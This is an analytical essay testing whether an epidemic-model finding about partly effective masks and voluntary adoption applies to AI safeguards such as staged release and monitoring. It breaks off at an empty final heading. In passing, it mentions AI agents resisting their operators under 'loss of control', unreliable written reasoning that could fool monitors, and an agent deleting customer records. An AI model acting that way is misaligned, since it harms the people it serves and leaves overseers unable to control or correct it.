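# Whether modest safeguards are enough against severe AI harms: testing a finding from epidemic models

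## What is being compared: epidemic measures and AI safeguards

Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures against infection other than drugs and vaccines, such as masks, physical distancing and hand-washing. Early in an epidemic, before a vaccine exists, a population has little else to protect itself with. No such measure blocks every infection, and each does less good when fewer people follow it. Epidemiologists therefore use mathematical models to estimate how much a partly effective measure can help. Liu, Sieber and colleagues (2026) used one such model in *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic* and found that even modestly effective measures can significantly reduce infections in high-severity outbreaks, because more people adopt them.

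Companies that develop AI also depend on partial protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, uses "safeguard" to mean any protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. It finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. The question is whether the epidemic finding gives any reason to think that such safeguards are enough when the possible harm is very large.

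Suppose a mask halves the chance of an infection passing between two people, and a safeguard on an AI model stops half of all attempts to do harm with it. Both are 50% effective. If the disease becomes more dangerous, more people may wear the mask, so the same 50% protects a larger part of the population. It is much less clear what happens to the AI safeguard when the danger grows, or who would correspond to the extra mask-wearers.

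Bengio and colleagues compare AI safeguards with vaccines, masks and hand-washing to explain defence-in-depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses. If two layers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, only a quarter of attempts get through. This argument is about how many layers stand between an attacker and the harm. Liu and colleagues' argument is about how many people use a single layer, so the case for stacking does not support it.

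### How an epidemic model works

Most epidemic models divide a population into groups and track the flow of people between them. In the standard version, the SIR model, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person who meets an infected one may catch the disease, and the transmission rate β sets how fast this happens. Infected people recover at a rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. New infections depend on how many people are infected and how many are still susceptible, so an outbreak grows quickly at first and slows as susceptible people become scarce.

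Liu and colleagues add births and deaths, at a rate μ, and let recovered people gradually lose their immunity, so the disease can settle at a steady level instead of dying out. They also split each of the three groups into people who follow a measure and people who do not, making six groups.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible and no one takes precautions. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) lists its three main factors: how long a person stays contagious, how likely a contact is to pass on the infection, and how often contacts occur. Someone who is contagious for five days, meets ten people a day and infects 6% of them will infect three people, so R0 is 3. In the model of Liu and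 colleagues, R0 is β/(γ+μ).

R0 can vary for the same germ because contact rates depend on how people live. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. Once some people are immune or take precautions, epidemiologists use the effective reproduction number, R, which is the number of infections that one case causes under the actual conditions.

### Effectiveness and adoption

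Effectiveness, written e, is the fraction of transmission that a measure removes where people use it. In Liu and colleagues' model, when two people meet, the transmission rate falls from β to (1−e)β if one of them wears a mask, and to (1−e)²β if both do. A mask that is 50% effective therefore cuts transmission to a half if one person wears it and to a quarter if both wear one. The model assumes that a mask protects its wearer as well as it protects others, a simplification that Liu and colleagues acknowledge could affect their results.

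Adoption, which epidemic papers usually call adherence, is the share of people who use the measure. It can change a great deal while effectiveness stays the same. For example, suppose that R0 is 3 and the mask is 50% effective.

- If everyone wears the mask, transmission falls to a quarter and R is 0.75. The outbreak dies out.
- If half the population wears it, an infected person without a mask infects 2.25 others on average and an infected person with one infects about 1.1. People without masks make up two thirds of the new cases, so R comes to about 1.9, and the outbreak grows.

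The mask is the same in both cases.

An AI safeguard's effectiveness is the fraction of expected harm it removes where it is in place, and its adoption is the share of developers or firms that use it. Stopping half of all harmful attempts may not remove half of the expected harm. Suppose 90 amateurs each make one attempt with an expected damage of $10,000, and 10 professionals each make one with an expected damage of $1 million. A safeguard that stops 50 of the amateurs and none of the professionals stops half the attempts but removes less than 5% of the expected harm. The two fractions are equal only if the safeguard stops severe attempts as often as minor ones and the people it stops then give up. The comparison with the mask assumes that both conditions hold.

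The 50% figure is also an assumption chosen to make the comparison easy, not an estimate for any real product. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that developers mostly test whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, apply a set of protections. This process doesn't measure the risk itself, so no one can tell how much the protections reduce it.

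### Two safeguards and two kinds of harm

Staged release means giving an AI model first to a small or vetted group and widening access later. Anthropic, a US developer, gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026) studies the programme in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Anthropic had made broader access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In June 2026 it released one model of this class, Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that another, Mythos 5, would go only to vetted partners.

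Monitoring means watching what users or AI agents do with a model to detect and stop harm. A developer may scan conversations for signs of malicious use and close the accounts involved, or read the reasoning an AI agent writes before it acts. Bengio and colleagues describe both methods as useful but imperfect, because some misuse is hard to detect and written reasoning can be unreliable.

These safeguards may have to deal with misuse or with accidents. In misuse, a person intends the harm, for example by using a model to write software that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. In an accident, no one intends the harm, as when an AI agent deletes a firm's customer records while trying to free up disk space. Bengio and colleagues call such failures malfunctions, and they include "loss of control", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. An agent resisting its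 operators therefore counts as an accident, provided that no person wanted the result, even though the agent may be as hard to stop as a human attacker.

Intention matters for the comparison because a person who wants to do harm can look for a way round a safeguard, whereas a virus evolves without intent. Bengio and colleagues also describe a third category, systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on jobs. They expect layered safeguards to play a smaller role there, and the comparison with masks is of little use for these risks.

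### What "severe" can mean

Liu and colleagues write of "high-severity outbreaks" in their abstract but do not define severity in the paper. In their model, it could mean either the transmission rate, β, or perceived risk, ξ, which is how bad people think it would be to be infected. A higher β makes the disease spread faster and also gives people more reason to protect themselves. Perceived risk enters the model only through people's decisions, so a higher ξ gives them more reason to protect themselves without making the disease more contagious.

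Neither quantity measures what a doctor would call the severity of a disease. Delamater and colleagues warn that R0 doesn't measure how severe an illness is or how fast it spreads. In *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*, Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) score influenza's transmissibility and clinical severity on separate scales, because either can raise the number of deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where they worked, uses the same two scales in its *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)*. It rates the 1918 pandemic very high on both and the 2009 pandemic moderate on both.

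Spread and severity can differ greatly within one pandemic. In 2009, the disease was more widespread among the young but far more deadly among the old. According to Reed and colleagues, about 26% of people under 18 fell ill and 0.005% of those who fell ill died, or roughly 1 death per 100,000 young people. Among people over 65, only 15% fell ill, but 0.18% of those who fell ill died, or 27 deaths per 100,000 people in that age group.

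Perceived risk can differ from both. In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, reports of confirmed cases put the share of patients who died at 0.3%, about ten times the estimate that Reed and colleagues give, which corrects for undetected cases. People who relied on the early figure would have thought the disease about ten times as deadly as it was, and might have taken precautions accordingly.

Writers on AI risk tend to use "severity" in yet another way. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so severity there means harm size, the damage that one incident does, regardless of how often incidents happen. Murray and colleagues separate frequency from damage in their models of cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success,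 and combine the four into an expected yearly damage.

Two threats can come out equal on that last figure and have almost nothing else in common. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Mass email fraud | Attacks on a power company |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 100 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Harm size, in dollars | 10,000 | 10 million |
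| Expected harm per year, in dollars | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attackers who learned the method from another attacker | 900 | 0 |
| Perceived risk: yearly harm the public expects, in dollars | 1 million | 100 million |

The fraud is the more severe threat by number of attempts. It is also the only one of the two that spreads from person to person, and this spread is the closest equivalent here to a transmission rate. The attacks on the power company are more severe by size of harm and by perceived risk.

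A safeguard that stops half of all attempts saves 5 million dollars a year in expectation on either threat, but the remaining harm is very different. The fraud still succeeds about 500 times a year, at 10,000 dollars each. For the power company, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year falls from about 65% to about 40%, if the attempts are independent, and a single success still costs 10 million. A claim that safeguards do better against severe threats therefore means little unless its author says which kind of severity they mean.

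### When the finding would carry over

In the model of Liu and colleagues, the outbreak affects how many people adopt a measure but not how well it works. People weigh the burden of the measure against the risk of infection and change their behaviour when the other choice looks better for them. The finding carries over to AI only if a graver danger leads more of the people who decide about a safeguard to use it, they do so because it protects them, and the wider use reduces the total harm.

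A different claim can sound much like the epidemic finding. Suppose that a monitoring system catches a larger share of attempts at grave crimes than of attempts at petty ones, perhaps because grave crimes take more steps and leave more traces. One could then say that a modest safeguard does more against severe harms, but the reason would be that it is more effective against them, and its adoption may not have changed at all. This claim might well be true. Supporting it would require evidence about monitoring, which a model of mask-wearing cannot provide.

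A law requiring every developer to monitor its most dangerous models would raise adoption, which looks closer to the epidemic case. But developers would then be responding to the penalty, and the result would depend more on inspectors and courts than on anyone's wish to avoid harm to themselves.

Even when no law requires a measure, it matters who decides whether to adopt it. A person who puts on a mask is one of the people the disease might infect, whereas a developer that pays for a safeguard may be protecting mostly strangers and could bear only a small share of the damage itself. Even if the finding did carry over to AI, it would not by itself show that modest safeguards are enough, because Liu and colleagues report a reduction in infections, and a safeguard can be well worth using without being enough.

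## The epidemic model: when people adopt a partly effective measure

Liu and colleagues modeled adopters and non-adopters separately because many earlier models treated both as equally exposed to infection. Each person in the model decides whether to wear a mask based on a single inequality, which determines how effective a mask must be before anyone wears it.

### Six groups and a choice

The six-group model uses weeks as its unit of time. An infection lasts one week on average, immunity lasts 13 weeks and a life lasts 50 years. Falling ill, recovering or losing immunity does not change whether a person wears a mask.

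Because immunity is short-lived, the disease never runs out of people to infect. If R0 is 10 and nobody wears a mask, the model settles with 10% of people susceptible, 6.5% infected and about 84% immune. Every infected share below is likewise the share of people ill at any one time, long after the first wave has passed.

The model gives each choice a payoff, which here is always a loss. A non-adopter loses only through infection:

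π_N = −β × ξ × J

Here β is the transmission rate, ξ is perceived risk and J is the amount of infection that a non-adopter meets. An infected person without a mask counts fully towards J. An infected person with a mask counts only as 1 − e, because the mask holds back a fraction e of the transmission. An adopter meets the same people, but their own mask removes a further fraction e of the risk, and they pay a cost c for wearing it:

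π_A = −(1 − e) × β × ξ × J − c

Liu and colleagues set c to 1 per week and ξ to 5, so people in the model consider catching the disease as bad as wearing a mask for five weeks.

People gradually switch to the choice with the better payoff. They learn from each other, so they switch faster when the gap in payoffs is large and when both groups are big enough to meet often. They stop switching when the payoffs are equal or when everyone has made the same choice. Liu and colleagues found that the final infected share depends very little on how many people wore masks at the start or how quickly people switch.

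They also examined the case in which the disease spreads so much faster than behaviour changes that adoption is effectively fixed. A higher transmission rate then leads to more infections. Their example is the early spread of SARS-CoV-2, when cases grew exponentially before most people or governments had responded. The finding about severe outbreaks therefore applies only once people have had time to react.

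### When a mask is worth wearing

Subtracting one payoff from the other shows that adoption pays when

e × β × ξ × J > c

The left side is the harm a mask prevents for its wearer in a week. At an R0 of 10, with nobody wearing masks, a susceptible person faces about 0.65 infections a week. At that rate, they would fall ill after about a week and a half. A 50% effective mask prevents half of that, or 0.32 infections a week. Each infection is as bad as five weeks of mask-wearing, so a week of wearing the mask prevents harm equivalent to 1.6 weeks of wearing it, which makes it worthwhile. At an R0 of 4, the same person faces only 0.22 infections a week and the mask prevents harm equivalent to 0.54 weeks of wearing it, so nobody wears one.

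To find the lowest effectiveness at which anyone adopts, Liu and colleagues take a population without masks, let the disease settle, and ask whether a single person would gain by putting one on. The answer is yes if

e > c(γ + δ + μ) / [ξ(β − γ − μ)(δ + μ)]

where γ is the recovery rate, δ is the rate at which immunity fades and μ is the rate of births and deaths. With their parameters, the right side is close to 2.8 / (R0 − 1). A mask must be about 93% effective to find any wearers at an R0 of 4, but only 31% effective at an R0 of 10. If R0 is below about 3.8, even a perfect mask is not worth wearing.

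If everyone wears a mask, the outbreak dies out only when (1 − e)² × R0 is below 1, so e must exceed 1 − 1/√R0. This threshold is higher for more contagious diseases, rising from 50% at an R0 of 4 to 68% at an R0 of 10.

The table compares the two and also shows results for a 50% effective mask. The figures in the last three columns come from solving the paper's equations for the steady state and do not appear in the paper itself.

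| R0 | Lowest effectiveness at which anyone adopts | Effectiveness that ends the outbreak if everyone adopts | Infected share without masks | Share wearing a 50% effective mask | Infected share with that mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 50% | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 70% | 55% | 5.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 40% | 65% | 6.3% | 31% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 31% | 68% | 6.5% | 61% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 20% | 74% | 6.7% | 99% | 5.3% |

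As the disease spreads faster, the minimum effectiveness at which people will choose to wear a mask (the adoption threshold) falls, while the minimum needed to end the outbreak if everyone wears one (the sufficiency threshold) rises. The two thresholds are equal at an R0 of about 5.8. Below that point, any mask people would choose to wear could end the outbreak if everyone wore it. Above it, people would choose to wear some masks that are too weak to end the outbreak even if everyone wore them. At an R0 of 10, these are the masks between 31% and 68% effective. The same distinction between adoption and sufficiency applies to safeguards unrelated to disease.

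The figures for ending the outbreak also depend on the assumption that the effects of two masks multiply. *Dynamics in a behavioral–epidemiological model for individual adherence to a nonpharmaceutical intervention* (Saad-Roy and Traulsen, 2023) uses an earlier, simpler version of the model, in which universal adoption cuts transmission only to 1 − e of its former level. In that version, a mask would have to be 75% effective to end the outbreak at an R0 of 4, and 90% effective at an R0 of 10.

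In either version, people who choose for themselves will not all adopt masks and keep wearing them until the disease is gone. As infections fall, J falls with them, and at some point the benefit of wearing a mask no longer outweighs the burden. Saad-Roy and Traulsen prove that a disease-free population in which everyone wears a mask is never stable. They conclude that even a measure strong enough to eliminate the disease locally would need a mandate to do so.

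### How much infection falls

At an R0 of 10, the 50% effective mask removes only about 13% of infections, although 61% of people wear it, because people in this model spend most of their time immune. Once behaviour has settled, a person without a mask is susceptible for about two and a half weeks, ill for one week and then immune for 13, a cycle of 16.5 weeks. The mask halves its wearer's risk, which doubles the susceptible period to five weeks but lengthens the whole cycle only to 19. Wearing a mask therefore reduces the share of time a person spends ill only slightly, from one week in 16.5 to one week in 19.

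About 57% of the people who are ill at any one time are wearing masks. Liu and colleagues point out that this is only because so many people wear masks, though it looks like the masks are failing. Among wearers, 5.3% are infected, compared with 6.1% of everyone else.

The benefit is far larger if perceived risk rises instead of the transmission rate. Suppose R0 is 4 and people come to see an infection as ten times as bad, so that ξ is 50. The share of people wearing the 50% effective mask rises from zero to 88%, and the infected share falls from 5.4% to 1.7%. The disease is no more contagious than before, so all of the extra mask-wearing reduces infections. When the transmission rate rises, much of the extra mask-wearing only offsets the faster spread.

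Liu and colleagues did not test a rise of this kind. They keep ξ at 5 in every simulation in which people can change their behaviour, and vary the transmission rate, the recovery rate, and the cost and effectiveness of the measure. In these simulations, the outbreaks they call severe are therefore ones in which the disease spreads fast or people stay infectious for a long time. Faster spread makes the 50% effective mask more useful than it was at an R0 of 4, where nobody wore it, but even at an R0 of 15 the mask prevents only about a fifth of infections.

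People's decisions depend on the burden of wearing a mask, c, and the perceived risk, ξ, only through the ratio c/ξ. Making masks ten times less of a burden would therefore have the same effect as making people ten times more worried. A health authority that wanted the fall from 5.4% to 1.7% could try to achieve it by making masks free and comfortable, without making people more worried.

However, people can be infected even when everyone adopts the measure. If R0 is 10 and perceived risk is again ten times higher, everyone wears the 50% effective mask, and 4.3% of people are still infected. Greater concern would not lower this figure, because everyone already wears a mask, so only a better mask or an additional measure would help.

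A better mask helps even when it attracts no new wearers. At an R0 of 10 and the original perceived risk, about 61% of people wear a mask whether it is 50% or 90% effective, but the infected share is 5.6% with the 50% effective mask and 3.2% with the 90% effective one. With a perfect mask, the infected share would be 2%, and 38% of people would still not wear one. Liu and colleagues conclude that policies to make measures more effective can substantially reduce the burden of disease.

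The paper claims that modest measures "can significantly reduce infections" in severe outbreaks. It does not claim that they end such outbreaks or bring infections down to an acceptable level, and it sets no such level. The paper contains no data, so "significantly" is not a statistical term here. The claim is true but modest if the word covers a fall from 6.5% to 5.6%, but if it means something like a fall by two thirds, the claim holds in the model only under some conditions, such as a large rise in perceived risk.

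### Why faster spread need not mean more infections

In the last column of the table, the infected share falls as R0 rises from 8 to 15. With nearly everyone masked, a disease with an R0 of 15 leaves about as many people ill as a disease with an R0 of 4 and no masks at all. Saad-Roy and Traulsen had found a starker version of this. In their model, whenever some people adopt a measure and others don't, the infected share does not depend on the transmission rate at all. Written with e for effectiveness, it is

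I = (μ + δ) / [e(γ + μ)(μ + δ)ξ/c + γ + μ + δ]

and β does not appear. With the parameters of the 2026 paper and a 50% effective mask, the formula gives 6.1% for every R0 between about 6.6 and 13.

The reason is the adoption rule. If some people wear masks and others don't, and nobody wants to switch, the two payoffs must be equal. This requires that e × β × ξ × J equal c, so the rate at which a susceptible non-adopter catches the disease, βJ, must equal c/(eξ). That expression does not depend on how contagious the disease is. If transmission rises, going without a mask becomes the worse choice, and more people put one on until the rate returns to c/(eξ). If transmission falls, people take their masks off until the rate rises to the same level.

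The same balance holds in the 2026 model, but there mask wearers are also less likely to fall ill. As the transmission rate rises, the risk to a non-adopter stays constant while more people move into the better-protected group, so total infections fall slightly. This is why Liu and colleagues write that higher transmission rates can result in fewer infections. Once everyone wears a mask, which happens at an R0 of about 15 for the 50% effective mask, any further rise in the transmission rate brings more infections.

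Saad-Roy and Traulsen apply their result to a government that introduces a second measure to make transmission harder, while masks remain voluntary. People notice that the risk has fallen and wear masks less, so infections may hardly change in the long run. This is risk compensation, taking more risk because a protection makes the activity safer. They recommend that the government also make masks cheaper or easier to get, because this lowers c, which does reduce infections.

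Vaccination, by contrast, reduces infections in their model, even though some people respond by taking off their masks. It leaves fewer people susceptible, and the risk to each of them stays the same because it depends only on c, e and ξ.

They also found that a very effective measure may attract fewer users than a mediocre one. In some of their examples they set perceived risk to 10, twice the value in the 2026 paper. With that value and an R0 of 10, their equations imply that everyone wears a 50% effective mask but only 76% wear a perfect one. *Seasonal social dilemmas* (Flores, de Azevedo-Lopes and colleagues, 2024) explains that not everyone needs to use a measure that works very well, and that a measure that works very badly isn't worth using. A high rate of adoption is a poor sign of how well a population is protected, since the perfect mask leaves 4.2% of people infected and the 50%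 effective mask leaves 5.7%.

### The conflict between one person and everyone

Both models are based on a simpler one. In *Individual costs and societal benefits of interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Traulsen, Levin and Saad-Roy (2023) held the level of infection constant and asked what people would do. They found that what is best for each person conflicts with what is best for everyone only at intermediate risk, because everyone wants to use the measure when the risk is very high, and it isn't worth using for anyone when the risk is very low.

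Flores and colleagues give formulas for the points at which one situation turns into the next. For a 50% effective mask, a transmission rate of 10 and the costs used by Liu and colleagues, the formulas give the following results.

- If less than 2.7% of the population is infected, nobody wears a mask, and the population would not be better off if everyone did.
- Between 2.7% and 4%, still nobody wears one, although everyone would be better off if all of them did.
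- Between 4% and 8%, some people wear masks. Universal use would still be better, but each person would rather leave it to others once enough of them are masked.
- Above 8%, everyone wears a mask by choice.

The band from 2.7% to 4% is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. In this band, masks would be worthwhile for the population, but nobody adopts them. A measure can therefore be worthwhile for a group and still not be adopted, because part of its benefit goes to people other than the adopter.

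The size of that part matters a great deal. Traulsen and colleagues consider a mask with a vent, which protects only the wearer because it filters the air they breathe in but not the air they breathe out. Either everyone wants one or nobody does, so no conflict arises. They also consider an imaginary vaccine that stops people from passing on the disease but not from catching it. Nobody who cares only about their own health would take it, however dangerous the disease became. In the models of masks, more danger leads to more adoption only because the mask protects the person who wears it.

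A measure also burdens some people more than others. Traulsen and colleagues give an example in which two people decide whether to cut down on social contacts. If neither does, each has a loss of 1. The burden of cutting down is 0.9 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. The second person cuts down, which reduces their own total loss to 0.7. The first person doesn't, but their loss still falls to 0.9. The researchers expect such outcomes to be common and to seem unfair, since people with a low burden or a strong fear of infection end up protecting everybody else.

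Flores and colleagues let the transmission rate rise and fall with the seasons, so the same population moves through all four situations in a year. How quickly people react matters here, although it hardly affected the steady state in Liu and colleagues' model. People who respond quickly put their masks on earlier in the season, but they also take them off sooner. Many of them have not been infected and so have no immunity, and the disease returns in a higher peak at the end of the year. Adoption that rises fast and falls slowly would keep infections lowest.

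### What happens if risk cannot rise for ever

Liu and colleagues assume that a person's expected loss grows in proportion to the amount of infection around them. If exposure is ten times higher, a 50% effective mask prevents ten times as much loss. In their model, the effectiveness needed for adoption therefore falls towards zero as the transmission rate rises, so even a very weak mask is worth wearing if the disease is contagious enough.

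But a person's chance of catching a disease in a given period cannot exceed 100%. Suppose someone's exposure over a few weeks would cause one infection on average if they could be infected repeatedly. Their chance of catching the disease at least once is 63%. A mask that halves the exposure lowers it to 39%, a reduction of 24 percentage points. If the exposure is six times as high, the mask lowers the chance from 99.8% to 95%, a reduction of less than 5 points, and the person may reasonably decide the mask is no longer worth wearing.

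Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote the paper on severe outbreaks, built this limit into a model in *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay*. In their model, people gain no immunity, and a mask protects only its wearer. As the disease becomes more contagious, the use of a 50% effective measure first rises, as in the other models, but then collapses to zero, and infections surge. Each person who stops using the measure makes the disease more common, which makes the measure even less worthwhile for everyone else.

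According to the paper's formulas, with its main set of parameters, adoption starts at an R0 of about 1.5 and collapses completely at about 5.1. Between roughly 4.1 and 5.1, the outcome depends on how many people already use the measure. If most do, they all continue, and if few do, they all stop. Adoption also collapses when the model places people in a network of contacts, but more gradually if some people have many more contacts than others. People with many contacts give up the measure first because they expect to be infected whatever they do.

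Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, found the same pattern in a model where people can choose between a face covering, social distancing and no precautions. People prefer a face covering to no precautions only when the share of the population infected is between two levels. For example, if an infection is ten times as bad for a person as wearing the covering, and the covering is 50% effective, those levels are about 2.4% and 44% at one of the transmission rates they use. People never prefer the covering to no precautions if its effectiveness is below a minimum, about 24% for the same tenfold difference, however common the disease is.

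Traulsen and colleagues note that adding up the risks of separate encounters is reasonable only while the overall risk of infection is not too high, since a person who is already likely to be infected has little reason to worry about one more encounter. At an R0 of 10, a susceptible person without a mask in the 2026 model is infected at a rate of 0.65 per week, which gives a 48% chance of infection within one week and 93% within four. Adding up the risks is therefore a tolerable approximation if people look a week ahead when they decide, but not if they look a month ahead.

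The idea that severe outbreaks encourage people to use weak measures is better supported if "severe" means harmful than if it means contagious. People who believe that infection is more likely may conclude that a mask is pointless. Liu, Zheng and colleagues find that publicity exaggerating the infection rate can make an outbreak worse by leading a population to abandon the measure altogether. Believing that infection would do more harm gives people a stronger reason to protect themselves, because even a small reduction in the chance of infection is worth more. In the same model, use of the measure may collapse once R0 reaches about 4.1, but doubling the harm of an infection raises that threshold to about 5.8.

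### Other assumptions, including fixed effectiveness

The 2026 model gives everyone the same cost and perceived risk, and has them compare payoffs in the same way regardless of their health. Immune people, who make up about 84% of the population at an R0 of 10 without masks, therefore decide as if they could catch the disease, and so do people who already have it. If people cared only about themselves and knew their own condition, neither group would wear masks. This would do no harm among the immune, who cannot pass the disease on, but an infected person's mask protects others, and without it every encounter with that person would involve at most one mask instead of two. Saad-Roy and Traulsen make the same simplification and mention that people who have recently recovered may see less reason to take precautions.

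The most important assumption for comparing this model with other safeguards is that the measure's effectiveness never changes. Saad-Roy and Traulsen also assume this, but they call it a simplification and leave variable effectiveness for future work. They suggest, for instance, that people who see many others without masks might wear their own less often, which would make the measure less effective as adoption falls.

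Real masks vary in effectiveness, and they work least well when the air contains the most virus. In *Face masks effectively limit the probability of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2021) modelled how the chance of infection depends on the number of viruses a person inhales. Surgical masks let through roughly 30% to 70% of particles. When the air contains few viruses, filtering out half of them removes about half of the risk. But when the air contains far more than it takes to infect someone, the half that gets through is still enough, so the mask makes almost no difference.

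For the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, Cheng and colleagues estimated the average chance of infection at about 0.8% to 4% per daily contact, which is low enough for masks to work well in most places, though not in some hospital rooms. Masks are therefore less effective where the danger of infection is higher. Cheng and colleagues also found that ventilation and distancing make masks more effective, because they reduce the number of viruses in the air. But Saad-Roy and Traulsen's model predicts that people will wear masks less once another measure has lowered the risk. Neither study combines the two effects, so it is unclear which would be larger.

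The adoption rule would still apply to a safeguard that became more effective as the danger grew. But e would then rise with β or ξ, and more of the benefit could come from the safeguard itself than from additional users.

All the models of mask-wearing also assume that people's sense of risk follows the actual course of an epidemic in some regular way. Saad-Roy and Traulsen return to the subject with researchers from other fields in *Interactions between immuno-epidemiology and individual decision-making for nonpharmaceutical interventions* (Saad-Roy, Abraham and colleagues, 2026). They list the independence from the transmission rate among the surprising effects such models can reveal. They also call for surveys that follow the same people over time to measure how their perception of risk changes as infections rise around them.

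## Evidence on whether people protect themselves more in severe outbreaks

In the epidemic model, modest measures do more against severe outbreaks only if people take more precautions as the danger grows. Liu and colleagues assume this response in their equations and do not test it against data. Other researchers have looked for it in phone records, death counts and an online game. In a rival model, people also respond to danger, but their response can cancel out the effect of a protective measure.

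### Shoppers in the spring of 2020

Between early March and mid-April 2020, customer visits to US businesses fell by about 60%. Most states and many counties ordered people to stay at home during the same weeks, so the fall alone doesn't show what people would have done by choice. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) separates the effect of the orders from that of voluntary choice, using phone location records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. It compares businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on different sides of a state or county border. In the Quad Cities area, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

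Businesses on both sides of such borders lost most of their customers. The orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits. A simpler calculation, which did not compare neighbouring businesses in the same week, suggested that an order cut visits by about half. That figure was misleading because governments tended to issue orders when the virus was spreading and people were most afraid of it.

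Several other results suggest that people stayed away because they feared infection. Visits fell further in counties with more reported deaths, and if the local relationship held nationally, the rise in deaths would account for about half of the total decline. Within an industry, busy shops lost a larger share of their customers than quiet ones. When some places lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

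The border comparison could still understate the orders' effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, a study of US states, notes that households may take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is severe. If people in Iowa stayed at home because Illinois had closed its shops, Goolsbee and Syverson's method would count this as voluntary. Evidence from other countries is more mixed. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries during the first three quarters of 2020. The death rate had an important effect on growth in some of their analyses, but lockdown strictness mattered more when they followed the same countries over time.

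### Transmission and deaths

A fall in shopping matters for the epidemic only if it reduces infections. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, looked for this effect in daily COVID-19 deaths from 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. They fitted one model with a constant transmission rate and three in which the rate falls as deaths rise. In one of the three, the rate at any time is

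β = β₀ × exp(−ζ × daily deaths)

where β₀ is the rate before anyone reacts and ζ is the strength of the reaction. If ζ is 0.05, the highest value they allowed, ten deaths a day reduce transmission by 39% and 50 deaths a day reduce it by 92%.

Each of the three models fitted the data better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. Deaths typically rose steeply and then declined slowly, but the decline was too fast in the constant model. The best of the three models overall had about a tenth of the constant model's error in Indiana. It did worse than the constant model only in Iowa and New York, although New York had more deaths in this wave than any other state.

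Leaving out behaviour also distorted the estimates. The constant model gave a lower R0 in every place, typically by about 1.3, because it averaged the fast early spread with the slower spread after people reacted. Yet it overestimated the share of people who would eventually catch the disease, typically by about 3 percentage points. Pant and colleagues found the same two errors when they generated artificial epidemics with a known R0 and response to deaths.

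These results are good evidence that transmission fell as deaths rose, but they don't show why. School closures and stay-at-home orders would have much the same effect on the equations as private caution. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, acknowledge that their own models do not separate voluntary from compulsory changes either. They fitted three models to deaths in the first wave in nine places, including Bogotá, London and Jakarta:

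- The first takes changes in contact from Google's records of people's movements.
- The second divides people who can catch the disease into a cautious group and an ordinary one.
- The third lowers the risk of infection for everyone as reported deaths rise.

The two-group model was probably the best in four places and the movement-data model in the other five, after accounting for the number of adjustable parameters in each. The two-group model is the closest of the three to Liu and colleagues' model, and it did well without any data on behaviour, which gives some support for treating caution as a yes-or-no choice. However, models that fit the deaths about equally well can give different estimates of the disease's characteristics. For Santiago de Chile, the movement-data model estimated R0 at 4.2, while the two-group model estimated it at 1.9.

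People may also respond differently to a disease that spreads widely than to one that kills many of those it infects. In *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2026) estimated how much transmission fell in Miami and Montréal as reported cases and deaths changed. In the first wave of 2020, it fell by almost 70% within six weeks in Miami and by around 50% within eight weeks in Montréal. In their model, most of the response in both cities was to cases rather than deaths.

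In Miami's second wave, by contrast, cases climbed quickly but began to fall only after deaths started rising fast in mid-July, and the model attributed nearly all of the response to deaths. Ward and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see the virus as less deadly than they had first thought. In the epidemic model's terms, perceived risk would have dropped between the waves, whereas Liu and colleagues keep it constant. More contagion alone would then not have made people careful.

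The Miami result is uncertain. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a slow response to cases can look like a response to deaths. Ward and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging both counts over 30 days, but their main model reproduced the second wave's cases poorly. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a thesis that tests theories of risk perception, finds that people's sensitivity to epidemic figures changes with factors such as cumulative deaths and signs of fatigue.

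### An experiment with a virtual disease

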